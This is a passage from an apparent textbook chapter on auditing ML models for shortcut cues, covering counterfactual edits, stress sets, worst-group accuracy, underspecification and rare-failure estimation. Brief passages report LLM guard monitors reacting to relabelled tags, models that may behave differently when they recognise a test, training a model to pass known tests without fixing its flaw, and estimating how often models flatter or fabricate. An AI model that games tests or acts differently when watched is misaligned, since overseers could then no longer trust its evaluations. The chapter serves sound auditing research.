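The subtraction assumes that the random changes add to the ones that ink causes. Counting the direction of each change avoids this assumption. Ink produced 70 − 10 = 60 extra melanoma decisions, which is again 6 points. If the 20 control changes split evenly, the control has no net effect and the answer stays at 6 points. If all 20 went toward melanoma, the net effect of ink would be (60 − 20)/1,000, or 4 points. An auditor should therefore report the direction of the changes as well as their number. With 1,000 pairs, the 95% interval around the 6 points runs from roughly 4 to 8. With 100 pairs and the same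 rates, it would reach down to zero.

To find out whether the ink makes the model less accurate, the auditor needs the correct diagnoses. Suppose that 60 of the 70 moles newly called melanoma are harmless and 10 are melanomas, and that the 10 newly called harmless really are harmless. The ink then turns 60 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones, so accuracy falls by 4 percentage points. Overall accuracy can hide a much larger drop in the group that the cue misleads most, so auditors also report worst-group accuracy.

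Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran this kind of experiment on 64 steps with the tag, half of them safe. One edit replaced the tag with one that reads UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL_CONTENT. Another replaced the names of tools with meaningless codes but kept their descriptions. The control changed only the spacing of the text. Language models can answer the same question differently on different tries, so the researchers put each version to the guard three times, in mixed order. These are the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with changes in the rate of blocking in percentage points:

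| Edit | Haiku 4.5: change in blocking | Haiku 4.5: change minus control | Haiku 4.5: accuracy | Luna: change in blocking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 73.4% | – |
| Reworded tag | −8.3 | −6.8 | 81.8% | 0.0 |
| Coded tool names | +11.5 | +13.0 | 62.0% | +1.0 |
| Spacing only (control) | −1.6 | – | 75.0% | +1.0 |

Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, so the edits changed only its false alarms. Relabeling the tag raised its measured accuracy by 8 points and renaming the tools lowered it by 11, although neither edit was meant to change what the agent was about to do. Luna hardly reacted to either edit. In the existing records, however, it had blocked safe steps with the tag 10 points more often than safe steps without it, so an auditor who checked only those records would have suspected Luna as well as Haiku.

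The evidence for Haiku is real but limited. After subtracting the control, the 95% range for the reworded tag is −12.8 to −1.6 points. The 64 steps were not a random sample, and the new tag arguably gives the guard better information, since it explicitly labels the text as untrusted. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did not have anyone independently check that the edits preserved the meaning, and they claim only that Haiku is sensitive to these edits, not that it relies on a shortcut.

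### A shortcut in a file name

The auditors in these examples already had a cue in mind, but Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs*, first searched for one. They studied a language model with 4 billion parameters, trained to predict whether a receptor on an immune cell will bind to a given peptide (a short piece of protein). The model reads reports from five analysis tools before it answers. It had an AUC of 0.81 on 4,898 test cases whose peptides were not in its training data, while a version without the reports scored 0.49, so the model seemed to be reasoning from scientific evidence.

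In the first stage of the audit, the researchers trained simple text classifiers on the tools' reports to see whether fragments of words or numbers predicted binding. On all five reports joined together, the classifiers did no better than chance (an AUC of 0.49 at most). On separate reports, they did best on the one from a tool that predicts how mutations affect a protein's stability, with an AUC of 0.64. The predictive fragments came from the name of a results file, which included the protein structure's identification number. Structures whose numbers began with 21 tended to be binders, and those whose numbers began with 17 tended not to be. A rule that used only the first two digits had an AUC of 0.70. Keeping the test peptides out of the training data did not remove this shortcut, because the link between numbers and binding held across the groups of peptides.

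This showed that the numbers predicted the label, but not that the language model used them. In the second stage, the researchers replaced every identification number in the prompts with a placeholder and ran the same model again. Its AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.50. As a control, they replaced the peptide's sequence instead, which took more replacements (about 64,000 against 51,000), and the AUC was 0.82. So the placeholders alone did not cause the drop, and nearly all of the model's apparent skill depended on the numbers.

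Whether a receptor binds depends on the peptide, yet in the control the model did just as well without seeing the peptide's sequence. Other parts of the prompt, such as database matches, still reflected the peptide, but the result fits a model that was not judging binding at all.

### Making the altered copies

Liu and colleagues could make their edits by searching and replacing text, but people usually have to write edits that change a passage's meaning. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that the designers of a dataset make small changes to its test examples that change the right answer. In one example, a sentence correctly describes a picture of two dogs face to face, and changing "two" to "three" makes it false. Unlike the ink in the ink test, this edit should change the model's answer. A model that relies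 on patterns of wording in the dataset will tend to keep its old answer, because nearly all of the wording is the same.

Gardner and colleagues made such sets for ten datasets. The best models of the time scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original tests. For many of the datasets, one person could produce about 1,000 edited examples in roughly a week. The researchers advise against automatic edits, since a program that can reliably change the right answer would usually have to be able to do the task already. They also recommend that editors not look at a model's answers while they work, so that the set isn't tailored to one model's faults.

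Researchers have also added edited copies to the training data, which is then called counterfactually augmented data. This is meant to break the link between cue and label so that the model doesn't learn the shortcut.

Templates take less work. The auditor writes a sentence with a blank, such as "A 54-year-old ___ reports chest pain", and fills it with "man" and then "woman". One template yields many pairs that differ in exactly one word, but they cover only the sentences the auditor thought of, and these may not resemble real clinical notes.

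Changing a single cue is harder in images. An auditor can paste a side marker into an X-ray by hand, as DeGrave and colleagues did, but can't turn an X-ray taken from front to back into one taken from back to front, because the two differ across the whole image. Generative models can now make such edits. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) built an editor that changes the direction of the beam, the patient's sex or age, or the presence of effusion (fluid around the lungs), and is meant to keep the patient's anatomy the same.

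To test whether edited images reveal shortcuts, researchers trained effusion classifiers on ten versions of a dataset, each with a stronger link between beam direction and effusion than the last. In the strongest version, 81% of the back-to-front images showed effusion, compared with 0.6% of the front-to-back ones. The researchers then edited each test image to reverse its beam direction. The share of images for which the classifier's answer changed rose from 11% with the weakest link to 47% with the strongest. As a control, they flipped, shifted or recolored the images without changing the beam direction, and the share stayed flat. The classifiers' AUCs on real images, between 0.72 and 0.84, were much less useful for detecting the shortcut, because the test images had the same link between beam direction and effusion.

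The 11% should not count as the rate for a model with no shortcut. Xing and colleagues call that version unbiased, but 18% of its back-to-front images showed effusion, compared with 10% of the others, so a classifier could still gain a little accuracy by using the beam direction.

The researchers also used the edited images for training. With the strongest link, an untreated classifier changed its answer on 59% of the pairs. Adding copies with the beam direction reversed to the training data cut this to 12%, and the AUC on real images stayed about the same (0.71 against 0.70). The researchers made the training copies with one version of the editor and did the audit with another, because a classifier might otherwise pass by adapting to one editor's quirks.

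### When the edit changes more than the cue

Generated images often differ from their originals in more than the cue being changed. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents an editor that adds a disease to a normal chest X-ray from a written instruction. A radiologist and a resident judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. When four existing diagnostic models were tested on edited images, adding one disease also raised their scores for others. Even in the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile places. Cooke and colleagues take this as a sign of shortcut learning.

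Their own reading study makes that less certain. For most other conditions they requested, 35–50% of the images showed an enlarged heart, and for fluid in the lungs, 92% did. If an edit meant to add a lung mass also enlarges the heart, a model is right to report an enlarged heart. The researchers acknowledge that the readers saw no real X-rays for comparison, which also weakens the realism figure.

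People can also miss differences that a network detects easily. Zhang and colleagues ran their detectives on a mix of real X-rays and ones made by RoentGen, the image generator inside RoentMod. Contrast alone separated them with an AUC of 0.05, equivalent to 0.95 with the labels swapped. RoentMod edits real X-rays, so its images may be closer to real ones than those RoentGen makes from scratch. But a diagnostic model might still react to the generator's contrast, and an auditor would then wrongly attribute the reaction to the disease that the edit was supposed to add.

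In *Beyond Target Scores*, Zhou (2026) measured how much image editors change findings they should leave alone. The editors increased effusion step by step, while a separate classifier scored 14 other findings from 0 to 1. With an ordinary editor, the median shift in these scores was 0.46. When Zhou limited how far the other findings could move, the median shift fell to 0.20, and effusion still increased almost as steadily. Some of the measured shift may not be in the images, because the classifier may have shortcuts of its own, such as raising its score for an enlarged heart whenever it detects effusion. Xing and colleagues had the same problem. Their estimate of how often their edits had added or removed effusion ranged from 32% to 47% for the same images, depending on which of six classifiers they used.

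An edit can also fail to remove the cue completely. *PRISM* (2025) describes a classifier that still reported medical devices in X-rays after an editor had taken them out. The paper attributes this to the link between devices and effusion in the training data, but traces left by the editor could produce the same result.

Text has the same problem. In addition to testing changes to the identification numbers and the peptides, Liu and colleagues replaced all the headings, tags and field names in their prompts. The model's AUC fell to 0.52, almost as low as without the identification numbers, although headings contain no information about binding. They interpret this as sensitivity to the layout rather than another shortcut. If they had tried only this edit, they could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

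*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), which uses edited photographs to test the explanations that vision-language models give, locates the object the editor was supposed to change and measures whether the changed pixels lie inside it. That works for a bird or a pacemaker but not for beam direction, which affects the whole image. For such cues, the best control is to run the image through the same editor without changing the cue, so that both images in the pair contain the editor's traces. Xing and colleagues did this when they measured the quality of their editor, but in their shortcut experiment they used flipping and recoloring as the control, which leaves no such traces. The rise from 11% to 47% is still good evidence, since the same editor's traces were present at every level of bias, but those traces may account for part of the 11%.

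### Cues nobody suspects

The auditor has to know what to change, however good the edit is. Zhang and colleagues' method needs a new detective for each additional cue. Xing and colleagues' editor can change only the variables recorded with the images, so it can't test an unrecorded cue. Gardner and colleagues point out more generally that such tests can reveal a fault but can't rule one out, because nobody can list every edit that might matter.

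Liu and colleagues partly avoided this problem by searching the tool reports, which didn't require them to suspect file names in advance. But they needed labeled cases and cues that a simple text classifier could pick up, and the search succeeded only because they looked at each report separately.

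## Stress tests on shifted data

Some cues, such as the beam direction of an X-ray, are hard to edit cleanly. But a large collection usually contains some real X-rays in which the beam direction suggests the wrong answer, and an auditor can test the model on those.

### Building a stress set

The auditor chooses a cue and sorts labeled cases by whether the cue agrees with the label. If the cue is surgical ink on skin photographs, inked melanomas and unmarked harmless moles agree, and the rest disagree. The auditor then changes the proportions of the two groups until the cue no longer predicts the label.

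An auditor can collect more disagreeing cases or hold them back from training. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes an example of the second approach with restaurant reviews. The researchers trained only on positive reviews that mention the ambiance and negative reviews that don't, then tested on 4,279 reviews that break this pattern. An auditor who can do neither can reweight the existing cases. If 50 of 1,000 cases disagree, counting each of them ten times and each of the others about half a time gives the two groups equal total weight.

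Suppose a model is right on 97% of the cases where the cue agrees with the label and on 60% of those where it doesn't. Its average accuracy depends on the mix:

- 95% agreeing cases: 0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 60% = 95.2%
- 50% agreeing cases: 0.50 × 97% + 0.50 × 60% = 78.5%

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, here 60%. Unlike the average, it stays the same when the mix changes. Compare a model that ignores the cue and is right on 90% of both groups:

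| Share of cases where the cue agrees | Model that uses the cue | Model that ignores it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 95.2% | 90% |
| 50% | 78.5% | 90% |
| 5% | 61.9% | 90% |
| Worst group | 60% | 90% |

The model that uses the cue has the better average whenever more than 81% of the cases agree, so a developer who compares averages on ordinary test data will pick it. The last mix reverses the link, which is a harsher test than breaking it. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, a 2021 study, models trained in the ordinary way on data with an extremely strong added cue did worse than chance when the researchers flipped the cue.

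Waterbirds, a widely used benchmark of this kind, consists of photographs of landbirds and waterbirds placed on backgrounds of land or water. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are rare in the 4,795 training images. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports that a network trained in the ordinary way was right on only 60% of these minority cases.

Before using a stress set, the auditor should check that it breaks the link between the cue and the answer by testing a model that sees only the cue. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) did this for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The answer can often be guessed from the wording of the second sentence alone, so the researchers kept that sentence and changed the first so that the right answer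 changed. A model that saw only the second sentence scored 49.3% on the new set. It never got both versions of an example right, because its input was the same for both. The full model, which saw both sentences, fell from 89.4% to 81.6% accuracy and got both versions right for only 63.5% of the examples.

A stress set can also target a condition, such as poor image exposure. Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026), in *Cracks in Embeddings*, tested four networks on chest X-rays with altered noise, brightness and contrast, and with attacks that search for damaging changes. The networks' AUCs fell by up to 0.12. Retraining the last layers on altered images recovered much of the loss for most of the networks. But the training and test images were altered in the same ways, so the gain doesn't show how the networks would handle unfamiliar alterations.

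Worst-group accuracy also depends on which examples are in the group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the make-up of the minority groups in three image benchmarks, for example by changing which bird species appeared on the unusual background. One training method had scored well on the original data, but its worst-group accuracy fell by about 35%.

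### How many cases a group needs

The rarest group is often the one where the model does worst, so the most important number in the report tends to have the widest interval. If a model is right on a share p of n cases, the 95% interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n) on either side. With p = 60% and 50 cases, that is 13.6 percentage points, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from 46% to 74%. To get within 5 points, the auditor needs

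n = 0.6 × 0.4 × (1.96/0.05)² ≈ 369 cases.

About 400 cases per group are enough for this precision at any accuracy. If only 5% of cases disagree with the cue, finding 369 of them by random sampling takes about 7,400 labeled cases, so searching for them deliberately is usually less work.

Reweighting doesn't solve this problem, because the estimate still relies on only 50 disagreeing cases. In the example, the reweighted accuracy of 78.5% has an interval of about 7 points on either side. With 500 cases of each kind, the interval would be about 2 points on either side.

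Testing many groups can also make a model look unreliable on one of them by chance. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the cases in each of ten groups, and the auditor tests 100 cases from each. The lowest of the ten scores will average about 85%. An auditor who finds a low-scoring group this way should test it again on new cases before concluding that the model relies on a shortcut.

### Models trained alike can fail differently

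D'Amour and colleagues call a training recipe underspecified if it can produce many different models that score equally well on held-out data from the training source. Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In the standard model, an infected person infects β others a day while almost everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. Early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only this difference. For example, the invented values β = 0.5 with D = 5 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.3 and fit the early data equally well. But at the peak, 23% of the population is infected in the first forecast and 40% in the second. The researchers found that the forecast depended on the starting value of D used in fitting.

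The random seed had a similar effect in the neural networks that the researchers retrained. They checked whether the retrained versions differed on stress tests by more than chance would produce.

Researchers made ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions differed only in the random starting weights for fine-tuning, the final stage of training on the task itself. Their AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data than on the standard test set. The difference held up after the researchers allowed for the sample sizes, which were 287 images from the new camera and 3,712 in the standard set (one-sided p = 0.007). They also compared the calibration of two versions and found it nearly identical on the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the new one.

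The evidence from their skin classifier is weaker. They again trained ten versions and compared accuracy across skin types. Accuracy varied more between versions for types II and IV than for the whole test set. Chance could easily explain the extra variation for type II (437 images, p = 0.29), but less easily for type IV (798 images, p = 0.03). They describe these results as exploratory. With only 109 images of type V, the margin of error on accuracy could be 9 points either way, too wide to say much about that group.

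Fifty versions of an image classifier had an average accuracy of 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records was sensitive to when staff ordered lab tests, which depends on hospital routine as well as the patient's condition. When researchers shifted the recorded times and removed tests unrelated to the diagnosis, two versions of this model that differed only in their random seed each changed many decisions, mostly for different patients.

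A stress test result applies to one set of trained weights, so an approver has to test the exact model that will be used. If several versions score equally well on ordinary data, a developer can choose the one that relies least on the shortcut, with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy. That version then needs a test on new stress cases, since its good result on the old ones may be partly luck.

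A model's result on one stress test is a poor guide to its result on another. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to judge sentence pairs, all with accuracies between 83.4% and 84.4% on one standard test. The versions' results on different stress tests were mostly only weakly correlated. Their similar accuracy on ordinary data matters because, as *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) points out, language models that are better on familiar data also tend to be better on unfamiliar data. Two stress tests can therefore seem to agree only because both reflect general ability. The paper removes the effect of familiar-data accuracy before comparing stress tests.

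Later work also found that the seed can matter a great deal, but how much depends on the model and the measure. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studied the share of inputs for which a program can prove that no small change alters the model's answer. Across ten seeds, that share had a standard deviation of 28.8% and a gap of 83% between the best and worst seed. *MVC-Bench* (2026), which tests medical models that combine images and text, found that calibration also varies with the seed, much more for some underlying networks than for others. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) shows that including seed variation in the usual statistical comparison increases the evidence needed to claim that one model is better than another.

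### WILDS

Deliberately built shifts are easy to interpret, but a model that performs well on them may still fail on the shifts that occur in use. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets with shifts found in practice, including tissue slides from a new hospital, wildlife photographs from new cameras and satellite images from later years. Some of the datasets test models on places absent from training, while others measure performance on groups that were present but rare.

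Models trained in the ordinary way did much worse under shift on all ten WILDS datasets. A classifier of toxic online comments was right 92.2% of the time on average but only 56.0% of the time on the group of comments where it did worst. A tumor detector was 93.2% accurate on slides from its training hospitals and 70.3% accurate on slides from another hospital. The researchers chose these datasets because they showed such drops, so an auditor can't use WILDS to estimate how often a shift does harm. The researchers also list five datasets with real shifts but no large drop.

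Where they could, Koh and colleagues separated the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the new data by training a second model partly on data from the test locations. On photographs of wheat, that model scored 63.3% and the original 49.6% in the same kind of fields, so much of the loss came from the shift. A dataset of police stops in New York gave the opposite result. A model predicting whether a stopped person had a weapon did much worse for some racial groups and locations, but training models specifically on those groups didn't reduce the gaps. They suggest that the records for those groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing, so low accuracy on the worst group doesn't prove that a model relies on a shortcut.

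Three training methods meant to make models more robust helped only on the toxic comments, where the best one raised worst-group accuracy from 56% to 70%.

WILDS also offers some evidence against a general problem of underspecification. The standard deviation between training runs was only slightly higher on shifted data (2.6%) than on familiar data (2.0%), excluding two datasets scored on small groups. Koh and colleagues suggest that training on data from several places may have helped.

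### When accuracy at home predicts accuracy elsewhere

If accuracy on familiar data reliably predicted accuracy under shift, an approver would need far fewer stress tests. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this with more than 3,000 models in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained each model on data from one source, then plotted its accuracy on held-out data from that source against its accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts, the points fell close to a line. For models trained on satellite images and tested on images from later years, the line had an R² of 0.984, where 1 is a perfect fit. Changing the network design, the amount of data or the training time usually changed both accuracies but kept the model close to the line.

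The line is clearest when each accuracy is converted to the matching point on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. In the researchers' simulation, the line had a slope of 0.7, and a model with 95% accuracy on the original data (1.64 on this scale) would have about 87.5% on the shifted data (1.15). A model with 90% on the original data would fall to about 81.5%, so the two models would keep the same ranking.

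Their explanation uses a simple model in which each class is a round cloud of points in a space with very many dimensions. The shift changes the distance between the clouds and their width, and also moves their centers in a random direction. With so many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction a classifier uses, so the move barely affects any classifier. The other two changes affect all classifiers alike. If an adversary who knows the models picks the direction of the move, the line can disappear. A shift in a shortcut resembles that case because it changes the feature that some of the models use.

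The linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on shifted data did not hold for the tumor slides in WILDS. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the hospitals they were trained on scored anywhere from about 50% (chance level) to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. The linear fit was also poor for small photographs with added random noise (R² of 0.44). R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the photographs.

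Later papers dispute what the lines mean. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many benchmarks show a line only because their shifted data don't change the shortcut in a harmful way. Take the invented models above. At a new site where the cue still agrees with the label in 90% of cases, the model that uses it scores 93.3% and the one that ignores it scores 90%. The model that was better at the original site is still better, so both points fit a rising line. At a site with 50% agreement, the order reverses. The satellite images may also lack a harmful shift, because the test pictures are newer but, according to *Spawrious* (2023), don't reverse the misleading links in the training data.

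Pooling results across shifted data can hide failures even when the data include harmful cases. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found groups of similar examples within widely used benchmarks where higher accuracy on data like the training data no longer goes with higher accuracy on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant features, can even reverse the relationship, so that the models with the highest accuracy on familiar data do worst on shifted data.

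Methods that estimate accuracy on new data without labels have the same weakness. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that they fail on datasets where a cue strongly predicts the label within the training data. An approver can therefore use the line for a shift that does not affect the suspected shortcut, such as slightly newer photographs from the same cameras. Testing the shortcut requires labeled cases where the shortcut and the correct label disagree.

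### Foundation models

Foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad data and then adapted to particular tasks, still need stress tests. D'Amour and colleagues also retrained the last stage of an image model first trained on 300 million pictures, and the resulting versions still differed much more on some altered images than on ordinary ones. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with text, did poorly on the wildlife and satellite images from WILDS without further training. Further training helped a great deal, but adaptation can also tie a model to its new data. In *WildIng* (2026), wildlife classifiers with adapters, small trained parts added to a foundation model, had larger performance gaps between locations than the original models.

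It is also hard to know which data are new to a foundation model. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that training sets collected from the web cover so many kinds of image that they may already include the supposedly unfamiliar ones. A good score on an old stress set may then show only that the model has seen similar cases. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) faced this problem in comparing models of chest X-rays. It counted one collection as unseen only because no developer's documentation mentioned it. The only collection that was certainly unseen had been released after all of the models.

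## What access to a model's internals can add

A stress test can only check for cues the auditor already suspects. Reading a model's weights, activations and gradients might reveal cues that nobody thought to test. But this access helps only if the auditor couldn't have found the same cues as easily by sending the model more inputs.

### The case for testing outputs only

A model can harm a patient or a customer only through its outputs, so an auditor who could test every possible input would not need to look inside it to find harm. Looking inside can even mislead, as with the clean skin classifier whose early layers encoded a microscope artifact that it did not use.

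An auditor can test a very small model on nearly every input. The two-input mole network from the opening section needs only 10,201 queries (101 × 101) to cover both inputs in steps of 0.01. But a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each with 256 possible settings, so the number of possible photographs has more than 362,000 digits. An audit of outputs therefore depends on choosing the queries well. An auditor who knew which ones to choose would need very few, and the main argument for internal access is that it can help with that choice.

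*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access should be the minimum for any audit, because the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more. Google went further in 2021 while lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input-output testing. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Even if it were true, it would do little to settle whether auditors need access to a model's internals, because a neural network's source code mostly describes its structure, and what the network learned is in the weights.

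### How many queries a rare cue takes

Suppose a cue occurs in 1 of 10,000 inputs. A random query lacks it with probability 0.9999, so 3,000 random queries all lack it with probability

0.9999^3,000 ≈ 0.74.

An auditor with that budget will probably never see the cue. To have a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, the auditor needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000 queries.

An auditor using random queries needs about 3 divided by the frequency of a cue to have a 95% chance of including that cue at least once. For a cue that appears in 1 in 10,000 inputs, that is about 30,000 queries, while a service that handles a million inputs a day would receive the cue about 100 times a day. If 3,000 random queries produce no failure, the auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failures more common than about 1 in 1,000.

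One input containing the cue is usually not enough for an auditor to notice it. If the model is wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs, 30,000 queries will produce about 1,500 ordinary errors and about three caused by the cue. The auditor also needs the right answers for all 30,000 inputs to find these errors.

These numbers assume that the auditor draws inputs from the same source as the model's eventual users. If the cue comes from a scanner that the test hospitals don't have, no number of queries there will reveal it. Some models may also recognize a test and behave differently during it.

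Auditors can use a limited number of queries to forecast rare failures without looking inside the model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each query produces a given bad behavior. The largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers can extrapolate the trend. Their forecasts held across up to three orders of magnitude, so a test of 10,000 queries could help predict behavior over 10 million. This should work best when many queries come somewhat close to triggering the failure. If the failure depends on a cue that has no effect until it appears, there might be no trend to extrapolate.

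### Directed search

How rare a cue is hardly matters once an auditor suspects it, because the auditor can add it to ordinary inputs. If 20 counterfactual pairs are enough to test one cue, each cue takes 40 queries, and 3,000 queries are enough to test 75 cues. An auditor with 1,000 candidate cues would need 40,000 queries. If an internal tool could cut the list to 50, the auditor would need only 2,000. The shorter list helps only if it still includes the harmful cue.

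A search can also make a rare failure more common without anyone identifying the cue. Importance sampling draws inputs from a changed source in which the failure happens more often, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. Suppose the changed source raises the cue's frequency from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Then 299 queries have a 95% chance of including the cue at least once, and 3,000 queries include it about 30 times. Each case counts for 1/100, so the estimated frequency is 30/3,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original frequency.

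It is hard to know how to change the source, but gradients can help. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on language models with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a model would choose a particular token (a word or piece of a word) next when given random inputs of a certain kind, such as strings of English words. They picked tokens that were the top choice for between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion inputs. To measure the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

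The search methods used gradients to find input tokens that made the target token more likely, then sampled those tokens more often. Other methods never looked for a triggering input. One of these recorded the model's activations on 65,536 ordinary inputs and split each set of activations into a part that pushes toward the target token and a remainder. It then combined every such part with every remainder, making about 4.3 billion artificial sets, and counted how many would produce the target. This assumes that the two parts vary independently. Both approaches beat random sampling, and the search methods did better than the others.

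That ranking is less useful to an auditor than it looks. Many methods returned estimates of zero, so Wu and Hilton fitted a correction to each method's estimates using the true rates, which an auditor wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same models and a measure that can score an estimate of zero without correction. The searches often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens, and so estimated zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but overestimated, especially for the rarest tokens.

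Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into more common steps. A probability of 1 in 10,000, for example, is four steps of 1 in 10. At each step, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them and repeats. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average, but their errors varied more from token to token. It generally did better than recombination when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, and worse when underestimates counted much more. An auditor who mainly worries about missing a failure might therefore prefer recombination, which overestimates.

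All of these experiments used tiny models, and the researchers knew exactly which output token to look for, whereas a wrong diagnosis is harder to specify. The methods that work on activations also don't produce an input, so an auditor can learn from them that a failure exists without learning which cue causes it.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applied importance sampling to larger models, including versions of Qwen and Llama with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The method adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations to push it toward a behavior such as flattering the user or inventing facts. It then samples answers from the altered model and reweights them to estimate how often the original would behave that way. The estimates were at least as accurate as those from plain sampling at every sample size. A stronger push produces more examples of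 the behavior but also makes the altered model less like the original, which can make the estimate worse.

### A limit on what an internal tool can add

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, prove a limit on how much an internal tool can help an auditor predict a model's yes-or-no answers. The auditor starts with the results of some queries and perhaps the model's own explanation of its decisions. Given a new input, the auditor guesses how the model will answer, either with the tool's output or without it. If the auditor makes the best possible use of everything available, then

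gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2),

where I is the information that the tool's output adds about the model's answer, beyond the query results, the explanation and the new input itself.

The information I is the average reduction in the auditor's uncertainty from also seeing the tool's output. If the auditor gives "yes" a probability of p, the uncertainty is −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p), measured in nats. It is 0.693 nats at 50%, 0.673 at 60%, and zero when the auditor is certain. If the auditor would be 50% sure of each answer without the tool and 60% sure of one of them with it, I is 0.693 − 0.673 = 0.02 nats.

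With 0.02 nats, the gain is at most √0.01 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points, and the auditor in this example gains exactly that much, from 50% to 60%. A gain of 5 points requires at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats. The limit is much looser for an auditor who already predicts well. Going from 75% to 80% takes about 0.062 nats, for which the formula would allow a gain of 17.6 points.

The proof assumes the auditor guesses the likelier answer, which is the best strategy. The auditor's expected accuracy is then 0.5 plus the average distance of the auditor's probability from 0.5. A tool can't increase that distance by more than it moves the probability. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits each move to the square root of half the divergence, a measure of how much the old and new probabilities differ. The average divergence is I. Because the square root grows more slowly as its input increases,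 the average of the square roots is at most the square root of the average, which gives the formula.

A fair coin toss has 0.693 nats of entropy, so 0.02 nats is only about 3% of that. The limit is therefore quite generous unless I is close to zero, which happens when the queries or the explanation already reveal the answer. Zhong and colleagues warn that a study can credit an internal tool with a gain that better questions would also have produced. In their experiment, the best internal tool's advantage shrank as the auditor got more queries.

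The formula holds the query results fixed, so it leaves out the benefit of a tool suggesting a better next query, which is how the tool saved queries in the example of the 1,000 candidate cues. It also covers only average accuracy. If a cue occurs in 1 of 10,000 inputs, knowing everything about it improves an auditor's predictions on ordinary inputs by at most 0.01 percentage points. On a test set where half the inputs contain the cue, the same knowledge could improve them by up to 50 points. A study of internal tools that reports only the average gain on ordinary inputs can easily miss their most important benefit for rare cues.

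### The case for internal access

Much of Casper and colleagues' case for access to internals is that it makes searching for a model's failures more efficient. To estimate the gradient for a photograph with 150,528 values by changing one value at a time, an auditor needs 150,529 queries. With the weights, the auditor can compute the whole gradient in one pass forward through the network and one pass back. Casper and colleagues point out that many query-only attacks are slower substitutes for this. Some estimate gradients from large numbers of queries, while others build the attack on an open model and then try it on a closed one.

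Most of this evidence comes from deliberate attacks, and the prompts that gradient searches find often look like gibberish. These failures matter if somebody may attack the model, but they are little help in judging whether a skin classifier relies on ink. To find such a shortcut, an auditor needs to test cues that occur in ordinary use.

They also argue that query tests depend too much on whoever designs them. A developer who knows the tests can train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. This is a good reason to keep the test cases secret, even if the auditor also has the weights.

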